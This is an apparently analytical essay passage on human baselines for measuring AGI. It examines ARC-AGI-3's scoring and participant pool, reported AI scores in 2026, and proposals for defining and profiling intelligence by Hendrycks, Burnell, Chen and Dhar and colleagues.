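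Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. The foundation calls humans the only proof that general intelligence exists, and it defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

### How people set the baseline

The latest version replaces the puzzles with small video games. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The 135 games each have several levels, and people usually need only a few minutes per game.

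The foundation set the human baseline by testing members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. The participants came from many occupations, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. But they all lived near enough to San Francisco to attend in person, and the analysis excluded those who rushed through games with little effort.

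About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. It revised or dropped the others. The report's claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one. If each person had only a 20 per cent chance of finishing a game, it would still have a 62 per cent chance of meeting this standard with ten players. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

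A machine's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the number for a person in the middle as the baseline. It divides the baseline by the machine's number of actions and squares the result, so a machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and the foundation caps the credit for beating the baseline.

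People who fail a level do not affect its baseline. If four people in ten complete a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, the baseline is 40. A player who matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game, then gets stuck, scores 67 per cent for the game. So 100 per cent is well above what an average person would score. The original baseline was even stricter because it was based on the second-best player.

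The figures for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, are even less clear. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that, according to the technical paper, an average of 75 per cent of the people who attempted a task solved it, while the test's website puts average human performance at 60 per cent without specifying which tasks are included. A machine that scored 70 per cent would be above one average and below the other.

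### Machines reach the baseline

In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. A system reached 99.9 per cent in less than six months.

| System | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
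|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran the higher-scoring test itself.

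The two set-ups differ in what the system can remember. In the standard one, the system carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the developer's software also keeps the system's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. The standard set-up nominally meets this condition, but people could remember their reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down. The set-up that preserves reasoning therefore seems closer to the conditions people had, although the standard one is better for comparing systems from different companies.

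ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had wrongly predicted that humans would remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

Astra was much more efficient than people in its number of actions, but far less efficient in money and energy. The score counts only actions and ignores the thinking behind them. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The foundation adds that most of that fee pays for people's time, and that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

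ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

ARC's makers say openly that they design each version to find whatever gap remains between people and machines, though critics might call this moving the goalposts. A low machine score at launch is then partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, much as a bell curve of IQ scores was a result of how Terman and Merrill chose their questions. The score shows that a gap exists but doesn't measure how much of human ability falls within it. If designers tried hard to find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and machines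 do not, and found none, that would be strong evidence that machines had caught up on tasks of that sort.

Testing for new ideas will make the human baseline harder to set. Ten members of the public can usually work out a small video game between them, but they may well invent nothing in 90 minutes. The designers may have to use specialists or allow much more time, and either choice would change what "human level" means.

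### Ten faculties instead of one score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides the score equally among ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence. An average like this can hide a serious gap, because a system that got zero for storing new memories and full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent but could not learn a job.

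In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, avoid this by giving a profile instead of an average. They object that existing benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their list has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

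One proposal is to give people and machines the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and report the percentage of people that the machine outperforms on each faculty. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a much clearer specification than "human level", though it leaves out many adults. It is still only a plan, and the published profiles describe imaginary systems. According to the proposal, good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still largely missing.

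One of their imaginary systems beats the median person on all ten faculties. Few humans would meet this standard, even though it consists entirely of human medians. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But people's scores are correlated. If they follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to one in 11.

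Percentiles also can't show how far a machine exceeds the best person in the sample. A system that remembers slightly more than that person and one that remembers a million times more would both rank above everyone.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some human faculties may not matter for artificial systems, and that machines may have abilities people lack. They make one testable claim, that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties on their list will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. If a machine with very poor social cognition did every such task well, their list would need revising.

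### Definitions without a human standard

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) considers existing definitions too centred on humans to compare people with machines fairly. He judges candidate definitions by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised for turning a vague everyday concept into a scientific one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. For example, defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

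He uses these criteria to compare six definitions, based on IQ, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, and prediction. He favours prediction, but adds that an intelligent agent must be able to benefit from its predictions. The short-sighted agent on the playground slide, for example, predicts perfectly but still does badly.

Chen's criteria tie the definition of intelligence only loosely to humans. The everyday concept comes mostly from comparisons between people, and he wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two machines. But Carnap required only that the new concept apply in most of the cases where people used the old one, and allowed considerable differences, so a definition could pass even if it ranked humans lower than they expected. Anyone who turned Chen's definition into a score would still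 have to choose which events an agent should predict and how much each one matters.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, and argue that measuring it requires neither belief in a hidden quality called intelligence nor a fixed list of tasks that reveal it. An engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can test it on all three without asking whether it has "athletic intelligence".

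They also report that models' ARC scores corresponded poorly to their results in answering questions, extracting information and programming, and to their popularity in LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but a weaker objection to ARC as a test of intelligence, since people may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out.

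Their average avoids the word "intelligence", but someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks, as Majumdar's example of the person and the calculator showed. Their second measure of generality, based on how an agent's success varies with difficulty, has a worse problem, because an agent that can do more can score lower. They credit the measure to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues but use a different formula. Under their formula, an agent that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets a generality of about 3.5, while one that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 gets about 0.3. The original formula rates both as fully general.

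### What a human baseline adds

A human baseline is very useful to test designers. If nobody can finish a game, it may be broken, and if people do much worse than expected, the instructions may be confusing. A baseline also helps readers interpret a score. Most readers would learn very little from a score of 0.259 in the worlds of Good and Evil without knowing that people averaged 0.237.

None of this confirms a theory of intelligence, because people with different theories can use the same baseline. Chollet thinks intelligence is efficient learning, and Dhar and colleagues doubt that it is a single thing, but both could accept that people finished 42 per cent of their attempts at the public games. A different percentage would not have counted against either view, because the designers would have made the games easier or harder, as they did whenever fewer than two people finished one.

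Human scores can support a theory if it implies something about them that the test's designers did not arrange. In a modest example from the 2011 study, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each world's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil repeat. Both people and the program earned less in the more complex worlds, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.44, so complexity accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in people's scores and 20 per cent in the program's. This is some evidence that the formal measure corresponds to difficulty for both kinds of agent, but almost any theory would predict that complicated patterns are harder to follow.

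A more decisive experiment would use tasks for which the theories make different predictions. Researchers could write pairs of puzzles with equally short programs on a simple reference machine. One puzzle in each pair would depend on the idea of an object or an inside, and the other on an arbitrary rule about numbers. People should do equally well on both if difficulty depends only on program length, but much better on the first if it depends on innate human knowledge.
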